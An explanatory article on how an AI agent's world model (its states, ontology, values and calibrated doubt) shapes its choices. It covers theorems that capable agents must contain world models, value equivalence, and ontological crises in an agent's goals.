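# How an AI agent's model of the world shapes what it does: what it takes to exist, to matter and to be unknown

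## What an agent's model of the world contains

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that uses a set of tools to work through a programming task. The agent's world model is whatever inside it predicts how the world will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. Some agents have a separate component for this, while others hold the predictive information somewhere in a network that wasn't designed to contain it.

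World models matter to AI safety because an agent that plans compares futures that its model generates. Something missing from the model cannot count for or against any plan. Something in the model that the agent gives no value will not count either, and even something it values highly will hardly count if the agent is almost certain that it is absent. An agent can therefore choose a harmful plan without any error in its reasoning. *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) makes the general point that if a computer system's world model is wrong somewhere, some of its conclusions will be wrong too, however carefully it reasons.

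### States, actions and expected utility

Most of the vocabulary for describing an agent's model of the world comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) builds it from states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

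A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, in the model's terms. It is full in the sense that an agent that knows the state could not predict what comes next any better by also knowing the earlier history. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might consist of the robot's position, its battery charge and a list of the rooms still to clean. An action is anything the agent can do in a state. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If a robot's wheels slip one time in ten, the action "forward" takes it from square 1 to square 2 with probability 0.9 and leaves it on square 1 with probability 0.1.

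A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the utility of a course of events is ordinarily the sum of the rewards along the way, with distant rewards often counting for less. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. To compare actions whose results are uncertain, the agent averages the utilities of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. That average is the expected utility of action a in state s:

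EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′), summed over every next state s′ in the model.

A gamble with a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of −50 has an expected utility of 9 − 5 = 4, so an agent that maximises expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed 3. The sum includes only the states in the agent's model, weighted by the model's probabilities.

### Acting without seeing the whole state

A real agent rarely observes the full state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, and that might be almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. This is partial observability. The agent then needs a belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible states (or, one level up, to the possible models). After each action it updates the belief in two steps. It predicts where the action will have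 taken it, using the transition probabilities, and then it corrects the prediction by how well each state would explain what it now observes:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s), summed over every earlier state s.

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, T is the transition probability and o is the observation. The agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, which the agent recognises on sight, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction; if a wall blocks the way, the agent stays put. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each non-goal square, moves east, and does not see the goal. Its belief becomes 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After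 a second move east with the same observation, the figures are 10%, 16.4% and 73.6%. The agent has learned a good deal about where it is, even though it has not seen the goal.

The same paper contains the classic problem of when to find out more. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward scores 10, opening the door with the tiger scores −100, and listening scores −1. Listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random scores −45 on average. After one growl from the left, the agent believes with 85% probability that the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door still has a negative expected score: 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 97% and the expected score to about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the growls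 on one side outnumber those on the other by two, or by five if hearing is only 65% accurate. The value of information is how much better the agent can expect to do by learning something, here by listening, before it acts.

An agent can simplify its decisions by ignoring the probabilities and acting on its single best guess, which control engineers call certainty equivalence. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that this is optimal in one classical setting, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The tiger problem does not meet those conditions. After one growl the best guess is right 85% of the time, but an agent that acts on it loses 6.5 on average.

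### Ontologies, written and learned

An agent's ontology is the kinds of things, properties and relations that its model can represent. Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists, but an agent's ontology may leave out most of what exists. Davis and colleagues compare choosing a representation to putting on "a strong pair of glasses" that sharpens part of the world and blurs the rest. Their example is an electronic circuit, which engineers usually treat as components joined by wires that carry signals instantly. A resistor has no length in this ontology, so nobody using it can ask how long a signal takes to cross one. The simplification works well until a device is fast enough for the delay to matter.

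In early AI, people wrote the ontology down. MYCIN, a medical program, used rules that linked symptoms to diseases, while another program, INTERNIST, compared each patient with stored prototypes of diseases in a hierarchy based on organ systems. The builders had to decide which conditions counted as diseases, and anyone could read their decisions and object. In *Toward principles for the design of ontologies used for knowledge sharing*, Gruber proposed that an agent commits to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the ontology's definitions, which can be tested without looking inside the agent. In a modern neural network, the categories form during training as patterns of numbers, and no one writes them down. Zhu stresses that these patterns need not match the true states of the environment one to one, and that success at prediction does not guarantee useful ones. A network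 that turns every observation into the same constant can predict its own next internal state perfectly, but that constant is useless for choosing an action. People could once look up whether an agent had a concept of, say, a bystander, but for a neural network this is a research problem.

### Explicit and implicit models

An explicit world model is a separate component that the agent consults when it plans. An implicit one is predictive information spread through a policy that was not built to hold it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction between explicit models, which simulate possible futures, and implicit ones, which carry knowledge in learned representations. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) instead uses "explicit" for simulators that people program by hand and "implicit"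 for models that a machine learns. A learned simulator that a robot consults before each move would therefore be explicit in the first paper and implicit in the second.

Language models are the important example of an implicit world model. They learn to predict the next token, a fragment of text, and Zhu explains how this one objective can teach the same network both to choose actions and to predict their results. When an agent's history is written as a sequence of observations and actions, predicting the next action is a policy, and predicting the observation that follows an action is a model of how the world responds. But a plausible continuation may not be what would really happen, and Zhu cautions that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. For this reason, some developers add a separate simulator, which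 makes part of the model explicit again.

The pieces are even more scattered in a working agent. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) finds partial world models spread across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and the code that runs the agent's loop, where engineers have trouble inspecting or updating them. A language-model agent also writes about its situation in its answers or reasoning. These stated beliefs are easy to read, but they may differ from whatever drives the agent's actions.

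The term has a second, more troublesome ambiguity. Some researchers use it to mean a representation of how things are now, and others a predictor of what will happen next. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum whose network converts the camera image into a position on a floor plan and computes the motor commands from that position. By the paper's criteria, this can count as a world model even though it forecasts nothing. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) likewise examines whether a network recovers the hidden variables behind its data. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, instead treats predicting the next state from the current state and an action as the core of the idea. An agent needs both to plan. The vacuum needs the floor plan to locate the stairs and a predictor to work out that driving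 on will end in a fall. A network shown to contain a map may therefore still be unable to predict the effects of its actions.

Reinforcement learning distinguishes between model-based and model-free agents. A model-based agent learns or receives a predictive model and uses it to simulate the results of actions, as the best-known game-playing programs do. A model-free agent learns a policy, or an estimate of each action's long-run reward, directly from experience. It has no separate simulator, though its policy may implicitly contain predictive information.

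### A pile of cloth

A small invented example shows how the parts work together. A robot in a recycling plant stands in front of a pile of cloth and has three options. It can compact the pile, which is worth 10 if there is only cloth in it. It can check the pile first, at a cost of 1, and then compact it or leave it depending on what it finds. Or it can leave the pile alone, for 0. With probability p an animal has crept inside. Crushing the animal costs 1,000, and the spoiled bale earns nothing. The expected utilities are:

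Compact: 10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

Check first: 10 × (1 − p) − 1

At p = 2%, compacting is worth 9.8 − 20 = −10.2 and checking first is worth 9.8 − 1 = 8.8, so the robot should check. If it had no way to check, it should leave the pile alone. Checking lowers the value by 1 but avoids an expected loss of 1,000 × p, so it is better than compacting without checking whenever p is above 0.1%.

This assumes the check never fails. Suppose instead that each look independently missed 15% of animals. After one clean look, the chance that an animal was there would still be about 0.3%, enough to justify a second look. After two clean looks, it would be about 0.05%, and the robot should go ahead.

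We can now remove one element of the model at a time, with the check perfect again and the real chance of an animal still at 2%.

| What the model lacks | Compact | Check first | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10.2 | 8.8 | 0 | Check first |
| "Animal" in the ontology | 10 | 9 | 0 | Compact |
| Any value on the animal | 9.8 | 8.8 | 0 | Compact |
| Doubt (p believed to be 0.05%) | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0 | Compact |

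The three defective robots all maximise expected utility correctly by their own figures, but each crushes an animal in one pile out of fifty, for a true average utility of −10.2 per pile.

If the robot's model contains no animals, adding a penalty of 1,000 for crushing one will not change what the robot does, because no state in the model can trigger the penalty. Ordering the robot to look inside may not help either. If it can register only cloth, it will record an animal as a warm, unusually heavy lump of cloth. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that its set of hypotheses does not contain the truth. To fix this, the designer has to widen the model's ontology to include animals and provide the sensors or training data that would let the robot tell an animal from a blanket.

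More information cannot make up for a value missing from an agent's utility function. Without the 1,000, compacting beats checking by exactly 1, whatever p is. Even if the robot knows there is probably a cat in the pile, it will compact for the small chance of a clean bale. Only a change to the utility function would alter this choice; better sensors and more careful probabilities would not.

A robot with a missing doubt has the right concept and the right value, but believes that p is under 0.1%. It needs better evidence or better calibration, which is the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right. A heavier penalty can sometimes compensate for the error. A robot that puts p at 0.05% will start to check once the penalty passes 2,000. But no penalty is large enough if the robot puts p at zero, as a robot that acts on its single best guess in effect does. Even a well-designed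 robot can become falsely confident, because if 2% of piles contain animals, it has a 36% chance of handling fifty piles without meeting one.

A model-free robot can also learn the right behaviour. If its training includes piles with animals in them and its reward includes the penalty, it will learn that compacting unchecked piles brings −10.2 on average, and it may never form a concept of an animal. But it has to crush animals to learn this, at least in a simulator. If the animals are missing from its training, or the penalty is missing from its reward, it has no way to work out the danger for itself.

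In learned systems, one defect can also cause another. Zhu calls a representation control-sufficient if an agent that uses it can do as well, by its given reward, as an agent that uses its whole history. For the robot that places no value on animals, compacting is the best choice unless an animal is certain to be inside. A representation without animals would serve that reward almost as well, so training on the reward alone does little to make the robot represent them. A missing value could therefore lead to a missing entity. If a designer later corrected the reward to value animals, the robot's model might contain no animals for the new reward to apply to.

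Someone who sees only the crushed animal cannot tell which robot did it. If a cat puts its head out of the pile, the robot that lacked only doubt now has overwhelming evidence that an animal is there, and it stops. The other two keep going. The robot that places no value on animals sees no reason to stop, and the robot without the concept of an animal doesn't recognize the cat as one. To tell these two apart, an investigator has to find out what each predicts, because the robot that places no value on animals expects a spoiled bale, while the robot without the concept expects a clean one.

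### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers have no table of a real agent's utilities to consult, and each way of studying agents addresses a different part of the problem. A theorem can show what must be true of every agent that meets certain conditions, but not whether a particular machine meets them. In experiments with small trained agents, the researcher knows the true environment and can change one element at a time, as with the robot above, but these environments are simple. In a language model, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact, such as a position on a board, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers must also alter the activations and observe the output.

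Behavioural tests work on systems whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, but several defects could explain the same act. Accidents involve real stakes and real surroundings, but each happens only once, and the explanation depends on what investigators can reconstruct. When researchers can replay an incident from a system in use, changing one fact or instruction each time, they can better distinguish whether the agent failed to represent something, gave it no value, or lacked doubt where it should have been uncertain.

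## Proofs that capable agents must model their world, and what they may leave out

Not everyone accepts that an intelligent agent needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. For example, a robot can cross a cluttered room without a map by turning away whenever its bumper touches a wall, because it gets the information it needs from the room itself. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) interpret Brooks as claiming that all intelligent behaviour can come from such loops of perception and action. They think later model-free agents have largely supported this view by handling many different tasks, though evidence is mounting that these agents form implicit models as they learn.

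If Brooks was right about capable agents in general, it makes little sense to ask what is missing from their models. But a few theorems are meant to show that any agent that performs well enough must contain a model, however its designers built it.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems predates Brooks. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat controlling a room's temperature.

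The title claims more than the proof establishes. Richens and colleagues read the proof as showing that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this pairing of states with actions as a model. But a regulator that does the same thing in every state also responds to each in one fixed way. For example, if a greenhouse stays at 20 °C in any weather as long as its vent is open, a controller that always leaves the vent open regulates it perfectly, without a sensor or any information about the weather.

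Nayebi (2026) explains in *What Capable Agents Must Know* why the theorem allows such cases. A constant policy, which always responds in the same way, can be enough for immediate control, but it fails once a task needs several coordinated steps. It can also score well on a test where the same answer is nearly always right. A more convincing proof has to start from tasks that a constant policy cannot do well.

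### Coping with changed conditions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from agents that still perform well when their conditions change. The causal model in the paper is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, a causal model predicts what happens when someone intervenes. Rain and flooded roads occur together, for example, but a causal model predicts that pumping water onto a road won't make it rain.

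The theorem says that if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of simple interventions, such as forcing a variable to a value or shifting it by a fixed amount, then in almost all environments its choices determine both the causal graph and the probabilities for everything upstream of its utility. The proof recovers these by finding the mixtures at which the agent's best choice changes. Suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly predicting whether a road is under water, and the road floods on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. With probability r we make it rain, and otherwise we drain the road. The agent knows r but observes nothing else. The chance of a flood is 0.9 × r, so the best prediction changes from "dry" to "flooded" when r passes 0.556. Someone who saw only the agent's predictions at different values of r could find this point and recover the 90% by calculating 0.5 / 0.556.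 A second series, in which we either prevent rain or flood the road ourselves, would reveal the 20%.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition for longer causal chains. An agent that keeps its utility high under many kinds of disturbances must have learned how the direct causes of that utility work. The same reasoning applies to the causes of those causes, and so on up the chain.

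No real agent is optimal, so Richens and Everitt also allow for some regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best achievable result. The agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from its graph. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

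The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on the state of the environment. If the recycling robot from the previous section cannot check for animals and loses 1,000 for crushing one, it should switch from compacting piles to leaving them once about 1% of piles contain an animal. Its switch reveals what it has learned about that frequency. Without the penalty, the robot never has to switch, so the theorem does not require it to represent animals.

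An agent can leave even some variables that affect its utility out of its model. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes how much the result varies but not its average, which an agent that maximises expected utility can ignore. They also point out that adding a new variable to the environment is not naturally an intervention. If no animal had ever entered the recycling plant, the arrival of the first one would therefore be a kind of change the theorem doesn't cover.

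Another condition is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment it is deciding about, which suits a classifier better than a robot. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this condition and prove a similar result for agents that act on their surroundings, such as an industrial robot that uses tools and transforms products.

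### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, though it may need several attempts.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, whether now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may also have to take a particular action there. A longer goal is a sequence of these subgoals to be achieved in order, and its depth, n, is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of operations, or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot will weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding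 an engineer.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent on any goal up to depth n. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside, except that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

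The proof uses this competence to measure probabilities. In the earlier example, the robot's action "forward" takes it from square 1 to square 2 with probability 0.9. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways, and its first action commits it to one of them. If it starts with action A, it then tries "forward" from square 1 a hundred times and meets the goal if at most k attempts succeed. If it starts with action B, it makes the same hundred attempts and meets the goal if more than k succeed.

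At k = 89, "more than 89" wins with probability 0.58. At k = 90, "at most 90" wins with probability 0.55. A perfect agent therefore changes its first action between 89 and 90. An observer who raises k one step at a time and notes where the action changes learns that "forward" works about 90% of the time. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the wrong bet at k = 90 would win only 82% as often as the right one. An agent with δ = 0.3 could switch one step early or one step late, so the estimate would be less precise.

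Each attempt uses two subgoals, one to get back to square 1 and act, and one for the result. With the first action, a hundred attempts make a goal of depth 201. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result yields a full table of transition probabilities. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

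The error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals, and roughly halves when the depth quadruples. Even an unreliable agent can reveal a good model if it can handle long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, an agent may achieve only a tenth of what the best agent would, yet its error bound at depth 901 is the same as for δ = 0.1 at depth 101.

The following figures are for depth 101 and δ = 0.1.

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error relative to the probability |
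|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 471% |

The guarantee is useful for a transition of probability 0.5, but for one of probability 0.01 it allows any estimate from zero to about 0.025. To limit the error to at most a tenth of the true probability, the guarantee needs a depth of about 220 for a probability of 0.5 and about 22,000 for a probability of 0.01. This is bad for safety, because many of the events we would most like an agent to know about are rare.

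A goal of depth 101 allows 50 attempts. An event with a 1% chance on each attempt has a 60% chance of never happening, so "at most 0" is a better bet than "more than 0". A perfect agent will therefore bet exactly like one that believes the event is impossible, and the estimate will be zero for both. The same is true of any event with a chance below about 1.4%.

Other goals, which the proof doesn't use, could test more precisely what an agent knows about a rare event. For example, an agent that has to choose well between a 1% event and six heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a 1.6% chance, must know more than that both are unlikely.

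The bound applies to the error in the model that an observer can recover from the policy, not to the error in the agent's own model. A perfect agent may know that an event has a 1% chance even though an observer would infer zero from its bets. An agent may also have learned a great deal about its environment but plan too badly for its policy to show it. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. To recover what the agent believes, they assume instead that it does well according to its own model rather than in reality. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes.

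An agent with only immediate goals, however, must reach its goal with its very next action, so it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. Their proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any values.

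They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. A simplified version of the procedure then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. As the depth of the goals rose from 10 to 50 to 600, the mean error fell from 0.171 to 0.157 to 0.155 for the least experienced agents, and from 0.066 to 0.034 to 0.031 for the most experienced. Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents had little more knowledge to reveal.

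All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's condition on δ. The procedure still worked, which is encouraging. But every agent was model-based. Each learned an explicit model and planned with it, and the procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but not whether a model-free agent would have formed one.

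### Random choices, hidden states and untested distinctions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that picks a side of every bet by coin toss always does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The guarantee is also weaker. For depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12 for a probability of 0.5, and from 0.015 to about 0.05 for a probability of 0.01.

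Cifuentes further proves that the result holds for agents that cannot see the full state, even in a world where every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the attempts it needs, so the only decision that matters is which side of the bet to take at the start. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent has to know the true probability to choose the right side, although it may never find out whether it has won. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes also thinks the result might fail if agents lost points for being slow.

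Nayebi takes a different approach to hidden states and doesn't require the agent to do well at every goal. The agent only needs low regret on average over a stated collection of tests. Each test is a bet on whether some observation will follow a given series of actions. If the observation has a 90% chance, an agent that always bets against it has a regret of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that averages a regret of 0.05 on such bets therefore takes the wrong side at most about 6% of the time. If the chance is 51%, always taking the wrong side gives a regret of only 0.04, so low regret is almost no evidence of what the agent can predict.

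The same argument shows what an agent must remember. Two recycling robots might face identical piles of cloth, but one saw a cat walk into its pile a minute ago. If the tests include a bet on whether something will crawl out, and the right answer is clear in each case, a robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must do badly in at least one of them. If no test depends on the difference, the robot can forget the cat without doing worse. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations when none of its tests depend on the difference.

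A yes-or-no bet also shows only whether the agent's probability is above or below 50%. A robot that puts the chance of an animal at 2% and one that puts it at 0.05% would both bet against it. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices on such bets may not reveal the underlying probabilities, and suggests offering the agent a lottery with known odds as the alternative. Given a choice between betting on an animal and a lottery with a 1% chance of winning, the first robot should choose the animal and the second the lottery. This is a promising way to look for a missing doubt, but detecting small risks requires closely spaced lottery odds. With 25 evenly spaced lotteries, the guaranteed precision is about 2 percentage points even for an agent without regret, which is as large as the probability the first robot gives an animal.

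Nayebi shows a further limit. An agent's choices can reveal what an action is likely to do, but generally not what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. They may cure the same patients, or each may cure exactly the patients the other doesn't. A doctor who doesn't know which is true can still choose well between the drugs on average, but cannot say whether a particular patient who died on one would have lived on the other.

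### What a model can drop without costing reward

The results so far say when an agent must know something. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out what a model can omit. They begin from the basic calculation in planning, the Bellman update. Given some function v that rates each state, and a policy, the update computes a new rating for state s:

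new rating of s = expected reward now + γ × expected v of the next state.

Here γ, which is less than 1, discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions v if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with these policies and functions will get the same results from either model, even if the models make different predictions about what will happen.

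The recycling robot's model could leave out animals. If the robot places no value on them, its three options are worth 9.8, 8.8 and 0. A model in which every pile is pure cloth, and an average bale pays 9.8, gives the same three numbers. Even a robot that does value animals could use a model without them, as long as compacting an unchecked pile is worth −10.2 in the model and checking first is worth 8.8. This robot would behave well. But if its designers doubled the penalty to 2,000, compacting an unchecked pile would be worth −30.2, and the robot couldn't work that out from its model.

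Grimm and colleagues show that the range of acceptable models shrinks as the model has to work for more policies and functions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. If the model has to work for only ten independent functions, under enough policies to cover all five actions, it may still have as many as 1,000 degrees of freedom. With twenty independent functions, only the true probabilities are acceptable. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which competence at a wide range of long goals is enough to identify the whole environment.

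Designers have good reasons to want the narrower model. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model has limited capacity, fitting it to predict observed transitions as accurately as possible can produce wrong value estimates, even when another model of the same size would get them right. They count MuZero, a game-playing program, among the systems that already follow the principle of value equivalence. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the principle as a way to disregard aspects of the environment that are unrelated to the task. This is a safety problem because the reward determines what counts as unrelated, so the model can again leave out an entity to which the reward gives no weight.

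### From ideal agents to real ones

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. In their setting, if an agent can achieve a wide range of long goals, its policy contains enough information to simulate its environment. As a claim about information, this is a serious challenge to Brooks. Part of his view is still compatible with the theorem, though, because the model can be implicit, even in a form that nobody would recognise as a representation.

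Real environments also break the theorem's assumptions in ways that matter for harm. The most problematic assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events such as crushing an animal. The proof needs this assumption because it measures each transition by having the agent bet on many repeated attempts. It gives no comparable guarantee about an action that can happen only once.

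The theorems also assume an ontology. In the work of Richens and colleagues, the world is already divided into states, and the goals refer to those states. The agent's competence then shows that its policy contains the probabilities of moving between them. If the states did not distinguish a pile with an animal in it from a pile without one, an agent could pass every test without needing that distinction. The information an agent needs for new goals also does not always prepare it for new conditions. Richens and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities can be insufficient to determine which of two simultaneous features of a state causes the other. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing this, but it may mispredict what happens when someone else changes one of the two.

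We rarely know whether the premises hold for a deployed agent. No developer can test a language-model agent on every goal up to some depth, and a benchmark measures only average performance over a limited set of tasks. Nayebi's version fits this situation better because it assumes only low average regret, and Nayebi suggests that the lottery method might be applied to the most advanced agents in open-ended settings. However, the method would show only what these agents can predict about events that someone thought to offer bets on.

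An agent's competence is therefore good evidence only of the knowledge its tasks required. Suppose an agent has successfully rearranged thousands of complicated journeys. If it then makes a plan that fails because airlines charge for changes, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since the agent could hardly have succeeded so often without information about how airlines usually respond. But we can infer little from its record about whether it represents the passenger who loses a seat when it overbooks a flight, unless its success on some earlier task depended on that passenger.

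## Arguments about goals that refer to things in the model

An agent can rate outcomes only as its model describes them, so its goal has to be stated in the model's vocabulary. If a recycling robot's model contains cloth and animals, its designers can write "−1,000 for a crushed animal". If they later install a model that describes each pile as a pattern of heat, mass and movement, the robot may predict the piles more accurately, but the word "animal" in its goal will no longer refer to anything in the model.

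Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects. The agent then has to work out what its goal means in the new model before it can plan again.

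### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc works with partially observable models that have a finite number of states. The agent's programmers wrote its utility function U in terms of an old model, and the agent now considers a new model more accurate. Its actions and sensors stay the same.

The method looks for a map, φ, that takes each new state to a probability distribution over the old ones. A new state is then worth the average of the old states it corresponds to:

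new utility of s = Σ φ(s₀ | s) × U(s₀), summed over every old state s₀.

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ in the opposite direction. With good maps, either model can stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should be true in reverse, and the two models should expect the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. He then chooses the maps that minimise the total:

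Σ D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

T₀ and T₁ are the old and new tables of transition probabilities for one action, A₀ and A₁ are the tables of sensor readings, and the sums run over all actions.

In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search from ten random starting points, and the best result was this map:

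| New square | Matching old squares | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which seems correct, but this example is easy because the agent can recognise the goal square by sight. If the goal had been the third of the four original squares, the same map would give the five new squares utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would then value the middle square about half as much as the fourth, even though nobody gave it that preference.

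De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It does not cover continuous models or agents whose sensors change, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, some searches ended in worse solutions.

Even with more computing power, φ could not mark a new state as having no counterpart in the old model, because it has to assign every new state to some mixture of old ones. Suppose the recycling robot's old model contained only cloth, and its new one also contains animals. The closest match for a pile with a cat in it might be an unusually heavy pile of cloth, which is worth 10. The robot would then know about cats and crush them anyway. Translation can carry over values from the old utility function, but it can't add a value for something the old model lacked.

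### The diamond maximiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a simple test case for this problem, an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, and the example avoids any dispute about human values. The ontology identification problem is the task of finding what the goal refers to in whatever model the agent ends up with.

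In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares describes how a goal that refers to things in an agent's model could fail when the model changes. The programmers find the atoms in the agent's first model and attach the goal to them. The agent then learns nuclear physics, and its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons as its basic objects. If it finds no carbon atoms there, every outcome in the new model is worth the same to it. Its choices will then depend entirely on whatever small probability it still gives to the old model.

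Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of its new model, which includes nuclear physics, and gives the other 0.1% to its old model, in which elements cannot change. It can either use nuclear reactions to turn other elements into carbon and make a million kilograms of diamond, or dig up one kilogram. The first plan is worth nothing in either model, because the agent recognises no diamond in the new one and the reactions are impossible in the old one. Digging is worth 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, so the agent starts digging. It is certain what each plan would do under each model, and its arithmetic is correct.

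Human chemists had no such trouble, and concluded that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons and their electrons all along. Soares thinks a good learner should do the same, but nobody knows how to write down the general procedure. The old definition also leaves some new questions open, such as whether a diamond made of carbon-14, which slowly decays into nitrogen, fully counts as diamond.

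In both de Blanc's corridor and the diamond case, people can at least read the first model. The designers of a neural network usually can't read its model, and the model's categories may keep changing during training, so they have to attach a goal to it without knowing what those categories are.

### People value things in their own models

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that the same difficulty arises between a person and an AI system that is trying to help. People mainly value things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the sights and sounds themselves. Statisticians call these inferred things latent variables. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model.

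Some goals refer to things that do not exist. For example, a person may want ghosts to be actually happy, not just to seem happy. An AI system whose model contains no ghosts has no obvious way to help. It would predict the world badly if it adopted the person's model, but what the person values may be undefined in the system's own model.

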